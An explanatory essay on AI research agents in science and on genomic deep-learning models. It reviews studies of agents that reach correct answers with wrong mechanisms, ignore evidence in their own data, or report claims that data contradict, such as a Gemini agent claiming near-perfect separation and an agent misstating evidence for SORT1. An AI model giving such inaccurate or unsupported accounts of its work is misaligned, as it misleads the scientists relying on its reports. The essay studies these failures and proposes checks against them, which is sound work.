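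A good answer was already known, which was to count the photons in each event that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first one and divide by the total. This early fraction is higher for muons because light from one short piece of the muon's track goes straight to the detector and produces a sharp leading edge, while light from the electron's shower is spread over about 10 nanoseconds. The measure works at 10 and 20 metres from the particle's path. At 25 metres, only about four photons arrive per event, too few for a reliable estimate from a run of 50 events.

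Eulig ran 20 episodes with Claude Opus 4.6, five for each of four prompts. Another eight episodes used Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, one per prompt for each model. The last two columns count the episodes in which the agent reached a correct answer and gave a wrong mechanism.

| Prompt | What the agent received | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini models |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The question and the simulator | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
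| B | The question, fixed distances, and a five-step procedure that included challenging its own conclusions | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| C | The early-fraction formula and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| D | Two candidate measures, and background that included a false claim about one of them | 1 of 5 | 1 of 2 |

An episode counted only if it met two conditions. First, the agent's result had to hold up when Eulig re-ran the agent's method on the agent's data, at the distances the agent had offered as evidence. Second, the agent had to defend the result with physics that its own data contradicted, or with a general rule that went beyond the distances supporting it. Eulig applied these conditions to the final reports, and an episode could not count if the agent gave no mechanism for its measure.

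That last condition affects how to read the totals of 4 in 20 and 3 in 8. Under prompt B, four of the five Claude agents gave up on arrival times and used the number of photons or a statistical classifier, without attaching a mechanism. The five-step procedure may therefore have removed explanations more than it improved them. If we exclude prompt C, which supplied the answer, agents attached a mechanism to the final measure in 14 of the 21 remaining episodes, and in eight of those 14 the mechanism was wrong or unsupported. That rate is higher than either total, but it comes from very few cases.

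The eighth case is a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent that claimed almost complete separation at 10 metres, although its own data gave a result close to chance. Eulig classed this as an ordinary failure because the answer was wrong too. An abstract of *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* on the conference website counts 4 of 8 Gemini episodes instead of 3, probably because this episode was classified differently.

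### A measure that worked for the wrong reason

The three Claude agents that failed under prompt A independently made the same mistake. Each correctly suspected that early light mattered, but measured it in a relative window, the first 20 to 25% of each event's own time range. Eulig compared this measure with the known one on the same simulated events.

| | Electrons | Muons |
|---|---|---|
| Relative window, 10 metres | 0.92 | 0.69 |
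| Relative window, 25 metres | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| First nanosecond, 10 metres | 0.17 | 0.37 |

At 10 metres the relative window separates the particles well. The agents said this was because the electron's compact shower concentrates its light in the leading edge. But the last row shows the opposite: the share of light in the first nanosecond is about twice as large for muons as for electrons.

The relative window mostly reflected the number of photons. At 10 metres, a typical electron event has 114 photons and a typical muon event has 14. More photons make it more likely that one arrives very late and stretches the event's time range.

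Suppose an electron event has 100 photons, with 95 arriving in the first 20 nanoseconds and the last at 100 nanoseconds. The first quarter of that range, 25 nanoseconds, contains at least 95% of the light. Suppose a muon event has ten photons, with seven arriving in the first 10 nanoseconds and the last at 40 nanoseconds. The first quarter of its range, 10 nanoseconds, contains 70% of the light. The electron event scores higher even if a larger share of the muon event's light arrives in the first nanosecond, such as four of its ten photons compared with 17 of the electron event's 100.

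By 25 metres both particles produce about four photons per event, so the relative window shows a tie. In a larger sample of about 500 events per particle, the order reversed, with 0.53 for muons and 0.48 for electrons.

All three agents noticed and reported that the separation faded with distance. This was an honest account of where the measure worked, but their explanation of why it worked was still wrong. They said it worked because electrons have the sharper leading edge, which was false even at 10 metres, where the measure worked best.

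The false reason could also mislead anyone who built on it. Someone who believed that electrons had the sharper leading edge might choose a narrower window for a detector with finer time resolution, expecting electrons to stand out even more, but with a one-nanosecond window the order reverses. Someone who only wants to sort simulated particles at 10 metres, however, can use the relative window without knowing why it works. Eulig accepts that testing the outcome is enough when a method will be used under the conditions in which it was tested.

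One agent under prompt D checked claims against its evidence unevenly. The background information included the false claim that electrons have the higher early fraction, which all five Claude agents checked against their data and rejected. The agent under prompt D then chose a different measure, the spread of arrival times, and claimed that the muon's track produces a spread of 10 to 15 nanoseconds. In its own table, the spread was 6.73 nanoseconds for muons at 10 metres, barely more than the 6.52 for electrons.

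### Regime shift and recomputation

Eulig proposes two checks for wrong mechanisms. The main one, a regime shift, has four steps and tests a claim outside the conditions in which it was first supported.

1. Find the agent's stated reason why the measure works.
2. Turn that reason into a prediction with a direction, such as "electrons will have the larger spread", for one nearby condition that the agent did not use to support the claim.
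3. Find data for that condition, or run the simulator once more.
4. If the prediction fails, send the claim to a person before accepting it.

The Gemini 2.5 Flash agent under prompt B argued that electrons have a wider spread of arrival times than muons at every distance because electrons produce a shower. In its data, the spread at 10 metres was wider for electrons, at 5.68 nanoseconds against 4.73 for muons. But at 20 metres it was wider for muons, at 10.25 nanoseconds against 9.10 for electrons, and at 25 metres the gap was larger still. The agent already had these numbers, so checking its explanation required no new simulation.

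The regime shift flagged four of the seven wrong-mechanism episodes. The other three used the relative window, and their agents had already reported that the separation faded. For these, Eulig recomputed a better measure, the fraction in the first nanosecond, from the same data. The explanation implied that electrons would have the larger fraction, but muons did. This check is as easy to run as the regime shift, but someone has to know the better measure in advance, whereas a regime shift needs only the agent's claim and trustworthy data from another condition. Recomputing a measure therefore suits replications and well-understood problems, and would be less help with a new discovery.

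Eulig devised the checks after classifying the episodes, so catching seven out of seven is weaker evidence than it seems. A regime shift can also raise a false alarm if the new data are noisy. The Gemini 2.5 Flash agent under prompt D claimed that muons have the wider spread. Its run at 25 metres triggered the check by showing the opposite, 8.04 nanoseconds for muons against 8.89. But when Eulig pooled many runs at 25 metres, muons had the wider spread. The order had reversed in 5 of 26 single runs, apparently by chance, so the reversal was poor evidence against the agent's explanation. The explanation was still doubtful, because most of the muon's spread comes from a few late photons rather than from the length of its track. Tests under a new condition need repeat runs, just as a benchmark gain does.

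Both checks can only rule explanations out. A wrong mechanism may predict correctly under every condition tested, so a correct prediction supports an explanation mainly when rival explanations predict something different. Asking another language model to judge the explanation is a weaker alternative, because that model is given only the argument and no new measurement to compare it with. Geng and colleagues warn that their own AI judges may accept confident conclusions that do not follow from the stated mechanism.

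### How far the result extends

The detector study is small, covering one simulation with five episodes per prompt for the main model and one for each of the others. Eulig wrote the classification rule and was the only person to apply it. The Gemini agents also ran in different software from the Claude agents, so the comparison between the two families is rough. The simulation data are public, so others can check the numbers behind each classification. The study shows that the failure happens but not how often, and newer models have replaced all three that it tested.

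No direct repeat with newer models seems to have appeared, but there are several studies from late 2026 on similar questions. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on repairing simulated 20-gene networks, each with one hidden fault. The agents could experiment on the genes, but had to name the fault before trying a repair. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both repaired all 20 networks in the main comparison, but scored only 55% and 35% respectively on naming the fault. All seven models were better at repair than at diagnosis, though for the weakest the difference was within the uncertainty. A repair can work without a correct diagnosis because changing a gene further down the network can compensate for the fault.

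The agents had usually seen the evidence they needed. Among networks where an experiment could separate the true fault from a rival, 91% of sessions included such an experiment, but only 30% of those sessions ended in a correct diagnosis. To find out where the reasoning failed, Gogleva and colleagues gave the models complete records of earlier sessions. When the models were also given two possible faults and the results expected from each in every experiment, they picked the right fault 88 to 100% of the time. Without the expected results, accuracy fell to between 51 and 74%.

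This matters for the regime-shift check, whose second step is to work out what the explanation predicts. An agent checking its own mechanism may derive the wrong prediction and then pass itself. Having a person write the prediction, or at least approve it before the run, would be safer. Agents also made the correct diagnosis 71% of the time when they had pushed the faulty component both up and down, compared with 4% when they had pushed it in only one direction. Some of that difference may be because agents that already suspected the right gene tested it more thoroughly.

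*From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (Xie, Long and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 300 tasks that includes something close to a regime-shift check. The benchmark uses mechanisms from published papers to generate results for conditions recorded in real datasets. An agent studies some of the results and writes down a mechanism. A separate language model, which sees only that text, then predicts whether the outcome will rise, fall or stay the same under conditions the agent has not seen. This scores the explanation by the predictions it leads to, regardless of its wording.

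On the harder tasks, a plain-language description of the true mechanism led to correct predictions 83% of the time. Explanations from the best agent, which used GPT-5.6 Sol, did so about 50% of the time. Some of the gap comes from missing answers. Each of the general-purpose agents failed to produce a valid answer on at least 11 of the 300 tasks, and Xie and colleagues treated a missing answer as an empty explanation, which scores about 17%. Giving agents a summary of how the results varied across conditions raised scores by 10 points, so the agents had overlooked usable evidence in the data.

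*An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) puts agents in simulated worlds with invented scientific laws and counts how many laws they find. Newer models found considerably more, and GPT-5.5 found all five in the chemistry world. But the score uses the best of three runs in each world and has no penalty for false laws, so an agent that reports three real laws and two false ones scores the same as one that reports only the three real ones. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that agents can find mechanisms, but it provides almost none about overclaiming. Geng and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear whether agents can understand mechanisms.

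### Agents that ignore their own evidence

In the detector study, the data that refuted an explanation were often already in the agent's files. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined agents' handling of evidence on a much larger scale, with more than 25,000 runs in eight areas, mostly in chemistry and materials science. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as identifying the ions in an unknown solution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B.

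The researchers broke a sample of the records into steps, such as stating a hypothesis, testing it, gathering evidence and changing a belief, and looked for patterns in those steps. In 68% of the records, the agent obtained a result and went on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It changed its mind because of contrary evidence in 26%, and it ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7%.

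These percentages come from the annotated sample, not from all 25,000 runs. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that the sample was 619 tasks and that the 68% counts tasks in which the agent ignored evidence at least once. One unused result in a long record may not matter much. Agents ignored evidence most often on the procedural tasks, in 82% of records, yet they completed some of those tasks very reliably. The 26% is a share of all records, including any in which the agent's first idea was right and needed no revision, so it is not the rate at which agents respond to contrary evidence.

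Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling, although it was also one of the models under test. Ríos-García and colleagues compared its labels with human ones on 25 records and found 96% agreement, slightly higher than the human annotators had with each other. The labels are probably good enough to show that the problem is common. The paper's title is broader than its evidence, which covers three models that already have successors.

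The study also suggests that better instructions will not be enough. The underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41% of the explained variation in success, and the software around it for 1.5%. On most tasks that needed hypotheses, giving an agent the opening steps of a successful attempt did not help. Success rates rose only when it received nearly the whole attempt. In the detector study, too, the five-step procedure that seemed to help Claude did not help the Gemini agents.

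Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, found similar behaviour in newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6. They took 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell data and edited the data files, either removing the evidence for the correct answer or reversing it so that the data supported a different option. The Claude agents answered 95% of the original questions correctly, but also 83% with no data. Only 41% of runs gave the correct answer with the original data, reacted when the evidence was removed, and followed the evidence when it was reversed.

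A good biologist might also distrust a file that contradicts well-established biology, so keeping the original answer is not always a mistake. But most of the agents that kept it never mentioned a conflict. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless labels on ten of the questions, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could analyse the data, but what they already knew about the genes seems to have interfered with how they used it. McDermott's advice to use names like G0034 is therefore useful with research agents, because hiding the names of genes, or of a model's components, is an easy way to check whether an explanation came from the data.

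### Scrambling the distant DNA

In the invented example, the agent says its model improved because the "enhancer contact module" links distant enhancers to their genes. In the ablation, most of the 0.005 gain came from the longer input. If the agent's explanation is right, the module should help more when the input is long enough to contain distant enhancers, but it added 0.001 at both lengths. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because that comparison had a standard error of about 0.0025.

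A better test is to change the data so that the proposed mechanism can't work. Suppose the starting model reads 40,000 letters of DNA around each gene and the winning variant reads 200,000. The researcher scrambles everything outside the central 40,000 letters, which destroys any enhancers there. The variant's gain over the starting model should disappear if it comes from those enhancers, so the enhancer explanation fails if the gain remains.

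Scrambling the letters completely at random would remove the enhancers, but it could also remove simpler information, such as which regions of a chromosome are rich in the letters G and C. These regions tend to have more active genes. *ETNet*, which describes a model of how enhancers interact, uses dinucleotide shuffling instead. This keeps the local composition of the sequence while breaking up the longer patterns that regulate genes.

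The researcher should also retrain the longer-input models on the scrambled DNA. A model trained on real DNA might do badly on scrambled DNA simply because it has never seen anything like it. The starting model doesn't read the distant DNA, so its score stays at 0.800. The invented results for 40 paired runs are as follows.

| | Real distant DNA | Scrambled distant DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Longer input only | 0.8040 | 0.8035 |
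| Longer input and module | 0.8050 | 0.8045 |

With the distant DNA scrambled, the winning variant keeps 0.0045 of its 0.0050 gain. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.004, as before, the drop of 0.0005 has a standard error of 0.004/√40, or about 0.0006. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −0.0007 to 0.0017, so at most about a third of the gain depends on enhancers in the distant DNA. The module adds 0.0010 whether that DNA is real or scrambled, so these runs give no evidence that any benefit it has comes from linking distant enhancers to genes.

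The longer input helps, but the agent's explanation is wrong or accounts for at most a small part of the gain. The model may be using the composition of the surrounding DNA, which the shuffling preserved, or it may benefit from the extra computation that a longer input brings. Replacing the distant DNA with blanks would help to separate these possibilities, since blanks also remove the composition. Finding out how enhancers work in a cell would take a laboratory experiment, not more tests of the model.

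Karollus, Mauermeier and Gagneur (2023) ran a similar test on Enformer, a model that predicts gene activity from about 196,000 letters of DNA. The title of the paper that introduced Enformer, *Effective gene expression prediction from sequence by integrating long-range interactions*, credits the improvement to the model's use of distant DNA. In *Current sequence-based models capture gene expression determinants in promoters*, Karollus and colleagues masked the distant DNA and measured how much worse the predictions became. With only 1,001 letters around the start of each gene, Enformer still explained about two-thirds as much of the variation as it did with the full input. The outer two-thirds of the input added only about 1%.

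Enformer also kept its lead over an older model, Basenji2, when it could use only about 40,000 letters of DNA, as much as Basenji2 reads. Most of its advantage therefore seems to have come from something other than its longer input, perhaps from having about ten times as many parameters. Karollus and colleagues masked the input of a model that was already trained, so they can't rule out that long inputs helped during training. Biology can't fully explain why Enformer made so little use of distant DNA, since about a quarter of the experimentally confirmed enhancers in their data lay in the part of the input it barely used.

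Newer models use distant DNA better. *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome is better than an earlier model, Borzoi, at matching enhancers to their genes, particularly when the enhancer and gene are more than 10,000 DNA letters apart, but that both models still underestimate the effect of very distant enhancers.

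## Moving from a model result to a claim about biology

A model can predict biological measurements well without representing what causes them. Measuring how much distant DNA Enformer or AlphaGenome uses therefore doesn't establish how a gene in a cell responds to an enhancer. Establishing that takes a different kind of evidence.

### Good predictions without the cause

Protein language models learn from amino-acid sequences much as chatbots learn from text. They can predict which parts of a folded protein touch each other, because parts that touch tend to mutate together during evolution. But as Cai, Kleist and colleagues point out in *AI for Biologists* (2026), these models have no representation of the physical forces that make a protein fold. Their predictions are useful, but they would be a poor guide to the effects of heat, or of anything else that changes the forces without changing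 the sequence.

A system can also get the right answer without using the biological data, as the agents in Zhang and Li's single-cell test often did. Cai and colleagues cite a similar test of BioReason and BioReason-Pro, which feed the output of a biological model into a language model. Both were just as accurate after researchers shuffled their biological inputs.

A gene-expression model can score highly without predicting any differences between people. The usual score is a correlation across genes, and activity varies much more from gene to gene than it does from person to person for the same gene. Suppose that the average activity of genes, on a log scale, has a standard deviation of 2, and that people vary around each gene's average with a standard deviation of 0.2. A model that correctly predicts each gene's average, and gives the same predictions for everyone, would miss only 0.04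 of a total variance of 4.04, or 1%. Its correlation across one person's genes would be 0.995.

Real models score far below 0.995, but a similar effect inflates their scores. Zhang, Tasaki and colleagues (2026), in *Disease relevance and replicability of deep learning gene expression prediction*, found that high correlations come largely from distinguishing switched-on genes from switched-off ones. Disease more often involves smaller changes in genes that are already on, which the models capture less well. The 0.812 in the invented example is also a correlation across genes, so it has the same weakness.

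### Testing the models on individual people

People carry slightly different DNA around the same gene, and some of these differences raise or lower its activity. A model that has learned how DNA controls a gene should be able to predict in which people that gene is more active. Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression from DNA*, using the genomes of 839 people and measurements of gene activity in their brain tissue.

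Enformer's predictions from the standard reference genome had a correlation of 0.58 with the average activity of 13,397 genes, which is a good result. Enformer was then given each person's own DNA, and the correlation between predicted and actual activity was calculated across people for each gene separately. The average over 6,825 genes was 0.01.

Results for individual genes varied widely around that average. For the gene DDX11, the correlation across people was 0.85, and Enformer relied on the same single-letter difference that a separate statistical analysis had picked out as the cause. For GSTM3, the correlation was −0.49, so people with higher predicted activity tended to have lower measured activity. Of the 598 genes with a statistically significant correlation, 195 (33%) had one in the wrong direction. Guessing would get about half of them wrong, so the predictions contained some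 information about direction. But on 184 genes with known causal variants, Enformer got the direction wrong for 43%, barely better than guessing.

PrediXcan, a much simpler method, detected the genetic signal by fitting a separate linear model to each gene using data from other people. On 1,570 genes, its average correlation was 0.26, compared with 0.02 for Enformer, and none of its significant predictions went in the wrong direction. The comparison favors PrediXcan because it trains on differences between people and Enformer does not. But PrediXcan can't predict the effect of a DNA variant that is missing from its training data, which is the main reason to want a model like Enformer.

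Huang, Shuai and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*. They tested Enformer and three other models on blood-derived cell lines from 421 people, using 3,259 genes whose activity has a known genetic component. Within one person, the correlation between Enformer's predictions and measured activity across genes averaged 0.55. When each gene was compared across people, the correlations for all four models centred close to zero.

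The four models often disagreed about the direction of the correlation but agreed more about its strength. If some genes were just harder to predict than others, the models should have gone wrong on the same genes. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models can often recognise that a DNA difference matters but not whether it raises or lowers the gene's activity. Drug developers need to know the direction because it determines whether a drug should boost the gene or block it.

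One likely reason is that these models were trained on a single reference genome, which contains thousands of genes but only one version of each. *Perspective on recent developments and challenges in regulatory and systems genomics* describes differences between people as harder to predict than differences between genes or cell types.

### How newer models do

AlphaGenome is clearly better than Borzoi, the best earlier model, at predicting whether a variant raises or lowers gene activity. The tests in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* used variants that geneticists had already identified as probable causes of differences in gene activity. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, AlphaGenome scored 0.80 and Borzoi scored 0.75. With a cut-off strict enough that 90% of the predicted directions are correct, AlphaGenome covers 41% of the variants and Borzoi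 covers 19%.

Whole personal genomes are harder, because a model has to weigh many variants without being told which matter. Shen (2025), in *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, tested 300 genes in tissues from a database covering 953 people. AlphaGenome's predictions correlated negatively with the measurements in 28% of the gene and tissue combinations, compared with 55% for Enformer. Some of these correlations were probably close to zero, and a gene counts once for every tissue, so the percentages are less precise than they look. The improvement is too large to dismiss, but AlphaGenome still did worse overall than simple methods trained on people's own data. Cai and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found the same gap for AlphaGenome and Borzoi.

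Training on personal genomes is a partial remedy. Spiro, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 689 people in *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes*. For genes in the training set, the model predicted differences in gene activity between new people about as well as PrediXcan. Training on personal genomes did not improve its predictions for other genes. Adding more genes to the training set also made predictions for the original genes worse, whereas we would expect them to improve if the model were learning general rules. The model seems to have learned which variants go with high or low activity at particular genes.

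Other studies using different models also found improvement for new people but not for new genes. They include *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes* (Drusinsky, Whalen and Pollard, 2026) and *Assessing large-scale genomic language models in predicting personal gene expression*. Results are more hopeful for processes simpler than gene expression. When Spiro and colleagues switched to DNA methylation, a chemical mark on DNA, training on people's genomes improved predictions in regions the model had never seen. *Training deep learning models on personalized genomic sequences improves variant effect prediction* (He, Palamuttam and Danko, 2025) also reports that training with matched personal genomes makes models better at predicting the effects of individual variants.

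### Predicting what happens when someone alters a gene

Laboratories can also turn a gene up or down and measure how all the other genes respond. Several deep-learning models are designed to predict that response. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven of them with deliberately simple baselines and stated the result in their title, *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*.

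One of their datasets came from a leukaemia cell line in which researchers had turned up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. For a pair, the baseline just adds the two single effects on a log scale:

predicted change for A and B together = change for A alone + change for B alone

If turning up A doubles the activity of a third gene, and turning up B triples it, the baseline predicts a sixfold rise when both are turned up. The baseline can't represent any interaction between A and B, and interactions are the main thing a more complex model could add. None of the seven models beat the baseline. For genes absent from the training data, a simple linear model, or even the average response to all the training perturbations, matched or beat the deep models. Cai and colleagues cite two other comparisons with similar results.

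The scoring is partly to blame. Suppose that disturbing a cell in any way changes the same 200 genes through general stress, and that turning up gene A changes ten others. A model that always predicts the stress response gets 200 of the 210 changes right without learning anything about A. A better model could score only slightly higher. According to Cai and colleagues, a 2025 study found this flaw in common scores, and Miller and colleagues (2026) then calibrated the scores by checking each one against an uninformative average and a positive control, meaning a prediction that ought to do well. On the calibrated scores, several deep models beat the simple baselines.

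The 2025 comparison is therefore out of date as proof that deep models add nothing here. A model that predicts the results of interventions is also closer to causal knowledge than one that predicts averages from a reference genome. But for any cell type or perturbation outside the tests, its predictions are still hypotheses that a laboratory has to check.

### What each laboratory step adds

Each test in biomedicine is slow, costly and only partly informative, as Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*. A computer, by contrast, can check a mathematical proof in minutes. The table lists the main kinds of biomedical test, roughly in order of how much they add to a claim that some part of a cell, such as a protein or an enhancer, has a particular effect.

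| Test | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Binding: does the molecule attach to its target? | The two can interact physically | Whether attaching changes anything, and whether they ever meet in a cell |
| Activity: does it do something measurable, such as speed up a reaction or block a receptor? | It can have this effect in the test | Whether it does so in a living cell, at natural amounts |
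| Removal: does the effect disappear when researchers delete or silence the part? | The effect depends on the part, in these cells | Whether the dependence is direct, and whether the procedure damaged something else |
| Restoration: does the effect return when they put the part back? | The missing part caused the loss, not a side effect of removing it | How the part works, and whether it matters in other cells |
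| Organism: does altering the part change an animal or a person? | The part matters in a whole body | Whether other species respond the same way, and whether a treatment would be safe and useful |

Removal experiments can mislead in both directions. Silencing an enhancer may lower a gene's activity simply by making the cell sick. Removing an enhancer may also change nothing, because many genes have several and the others make up for the loss. Putting the removed part back addresses the first problem but not the second. This is most informative when researchers also put back a version with one specific defect, such as a protein that can no longer bind its target. If the normal version restores the effect and the defective one does not, the binding matters for the effect.

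Research on cholesterol combined several of these steps. People with one version of a single DNA letter on chromosome 1 tend to have lower LDL cholesterol. Musunuru, Strong and colleagues (2010) found that this version creates a binding site for a protein that regulates genes, and that it raises the activity of a gene called SORT1 in the liver. They then raised and lowered the gene's activity in the livers of mice, which changed the animals' cholesterol. In the same year, Kjolby and colleagues reported that mice without the gene had lower cholesterol, although the other results suggested it would be higher. The mouse experiments established that SORT1 affects cholesterol, but did not at first establish whether the gene raises or lowers it.

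Cai and colleagues describe an agent that correctly named SORT1 as the gene responsible but gave bad evidence for it. The agent cited AlphaGenome's score for SORT1, although AlphaGenome had scored two neighbouring genes higher. The agent also reported that the variant lowers SORT1 activity, although experiments show that the variant raises it. A reviewer who checked only the gene's name would have passed the report.

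### Kosmos

Kosmos, an agent system that Edison Scientific released in November 2025, analyses data and reads papers but does not run laboratory experiments. A user gives it a dataset and a question, and it works for up to 12 hours, then writes a report that links each statement to code or to a publication. For the paper *Kosmos* (2025), independent scientists checked 102 statements from three of these reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. That share varied a good deal with the kind of statement. The counts below are inferred from the published percentages.

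| Kind of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines results | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

The 57.9% rate for interpretive statements is based on only 19 statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 80%. Still, the gap between interpretive statements and the rest is unlikely to be due to chance. Most claims about biology are interpretations, so someone deciding whether to believe one should start from 57.9% rather than the headline 79.4%.

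The paper reports, as one of its discoveries, that high blood levels of the enzyme SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart muscle. Kosmos inferred this from inherited DNA differences that raise or lower the enzyme's level. Because people don't choose their genes, these differences serve as a kind of natural experiment and give better evidence than an ordinary correlation. The inference could still be wrong if the same DNA differences affect the heart by some other route. Changing the level of SOD2 directly and then measuring the scarring would rule that out.

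### Claude's protein binders

Anthropic's work on protein binders included laboratory tests, but only those in the first row of the table of tests. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, as many drugs do. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview designed new binders. Working for 24 to 48 hours from a long written protocol, the models chose where on each target the binder should attach, ran publicly available design programs and delivered 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and measured the proteins without knowing which model had designed which.

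Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound their targets, and at least one design bound for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable measurements. The evidence for binding is strong because two laboratories used different methods and their results agreed for 89% of the 1,235 designs that both measured. Many designs were variations on the same basic shape, or backbone, so the attempts were not all independent. But counting only the top-ranked design for each of the 809 backbones gives nearly the same success rate, 24.7% instead of 26.8%.

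Computer scores could not have replaced this step. Among designs for the same target, those with higher confidence scores were more likely to bind, but the scores were of little use for predicting which targets would fail. The three least successful targets yielded four binders from 210 designs, yet their median scores were between 0.68 and 0.70, close to the medians of 0.72 for two much more successful targets.

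Nobody tested what the binders do, which Shanehsazzadeh calls the study's chief limitation. One target was TNFα, a protein that triggers inflammation. Drugs such as Humira work by blocking it. Twelve of Claude's 150 designs for TNFα bound to it. In the computer models, some of them sit where a blocker should, across the groove where TNFα meets its receptor. To find out whether they block TNFα, researchers would have to add them to cells that respond to it and see whether the response stops.

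Nobody determined the structure of a bound design either, so the position in that groove is a prediction. Results with mouse proteins give a small reason for caution about such predictions. Only some binders also attached to the mouse version of their target. If the predicted positions were right, binders that touch the places where the mouse and human proteins differ should fail more often on the mouse version, but Shanehsazzadeh found no such pattern. Proteins tolerate many small differences, so this doesn't show that the predictions are wrong, but it is a further reason to solve the structures.

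Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a high-affinity binder as "just the first step" and still far from a medicine. Adaptyv, the company that ran one of the laboratories, lists the later steps: a stable form that a factory can make, an effect in living cells and then in more realistic tissue models, and safety and benefit in patients.

Anthropic was less careful in comparing Claude with people. The announcement describes Claude as designing binders "as well as (or even better than) leading human experts". This comparison is based on public competitions for six of the targets, where Claude's success rate was higher on four and statistically indistinguishable on two. However, Claude's reading list included results from four of those competitions, and the entrants had different budgets and rules. Shanehsazzadeh is more accurate in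 the technical report, noting that no human experts ran a matched campaign and making no claim that Claude's designs are better than those an expert would produce with the same tools and budget.

### Robin

The evidence for Robin's best-known result includes an effect in living cells, not just binding. The non-profit FutureHouse presented the system in the preprint *Robin* (2025). Robin's agents looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in which cells at the back of the eye slowly die. These cells normally engulf and digest the worn-out tips of the eye's light-sensing cells, and Robin proposed finding a drug that makes them engulf more.

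Scientists tested Robin's suggestions on a line of human retinal cells. Y-27632, a laboratory compound that blocks the enzyme ROCK, increased engulfing. Robin analysed the results and proposed more drugs. One of them, ripasudil, also blocks ROCK and increased engulfing. Doctors in Japan already prescribe it for glaucoma.

The preprint's abstract called ripasudil a novel treatment for the disease, but the experiment supports a narrower claim, that the drug increases how much these cells engulf in a dish. The experiment did not test whether the drug does the same in an ageing eye at a dose the eye can tolerate, or whether more engulfing would slow the disease. The study included no patients, and only a clinical trial that followed people's sight, or the spread of damage in their retinas, could show a benefit. The leukaemia drugs proposed by Google's AI co-scientist had also shown an effect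 only in cells.

Robin's explanation for the effect has weaker support than the effect itself. Robin suggested measuring which genes change their activity after treatment, and the scientists did this with Y-27632. The drug increased the activity of ABCA1, a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells. ABCA1 is a reasonable candidate for the mechanism, since the material these cells engulf is rich in fat. But a drug like this changes the activity of many genes, and ABCA1 might rise because the cells are engulfing more, or for an unrelated reason. The removal test would be to silence ABCA1 and add ripasudil. If the cells still engulf more, the effect doesn't depend on ABCA1. If they don't, restoring ABCA1 should bring the effect back.

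The result was also less novel than it sounded. Zandi and colleagues had already linked ROCK to macular degeneration in 2015, through its effect on immune cells. Robin added a particular drug for the dry form of the disease, acting through engulfing. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2026. Cai and colleagues cite it among the prominent agent studies that still rely on human scientists to run experiments and interpret the results.

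### Silencing the enhancers in the invented example

The agent in the invented example claims to have discovered how enhancers find their genes. Scrambling the distant DNA tested only the model, so the next step is to silence real enhancers and compare the effects with the model's predictions.

The researcher picks 60 stretches of DNA that look like active enhancers. Each lies between 20,000 and 100,000 letters from the start of a gene, within the winning variant's input but outside the starting model's. Before any laboratory work, the researcher scrambles each stretch in the model's input and records how far the gene's predicted activity falls. The researcher does this for both the variant with the "enhancer contact module" and the longer-input model without it. The baseline is a simple rule that closer enhancers matter more.

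In the laboratory, the researcher uses CRISPR interference. A short guide molecule directs a disabled form of the DNA-cutting protein Cas9 to a chosen stretch of DNA, where an attached repressor shuts that stretch down without cutting it. The experiment needs several guides for each enhancer, in case one also hits something else. It also needs guides with no target, to measure the effects of the procedure itself, and guides aimed at the start of each gene, to show that the experiment can detect a fall in that gene's activity.

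Silencing lowers the gene's activity in 18 of the 60 cases. The table shows how many of those 18 were among the 15 enhancers that each method ranked highest.

| Method | Real effects among its top 15 |
|---|---|
| Longer input and module | 7 |
| Longer input only | 7 |
| Closest enhancers first | 9 |
| Random choice, on average | 4.5 |

Random choice would find seven or more about one time in ten, so this is only weak evidence that either model can pick out the enhancers that matter. It would find nine or more, as the distance rule did, about one time in 180. The difference between seven and nine is well within chance, so the distance rule may not be better. But the module was supposed to link enhancers to genes, and the model with it did no better than the model without it. The variant also greatly underestimated the effects, predicting a 2% fall in activity for the 18 real cases, where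 the average fall was 35%.

On data from a published set of enhancer-silencing experiments, AlphaGenome matched enhancers to their genes almost as accurately as a model trained for the task, and clearly better than a rule based on the distance between enhancer and gene.

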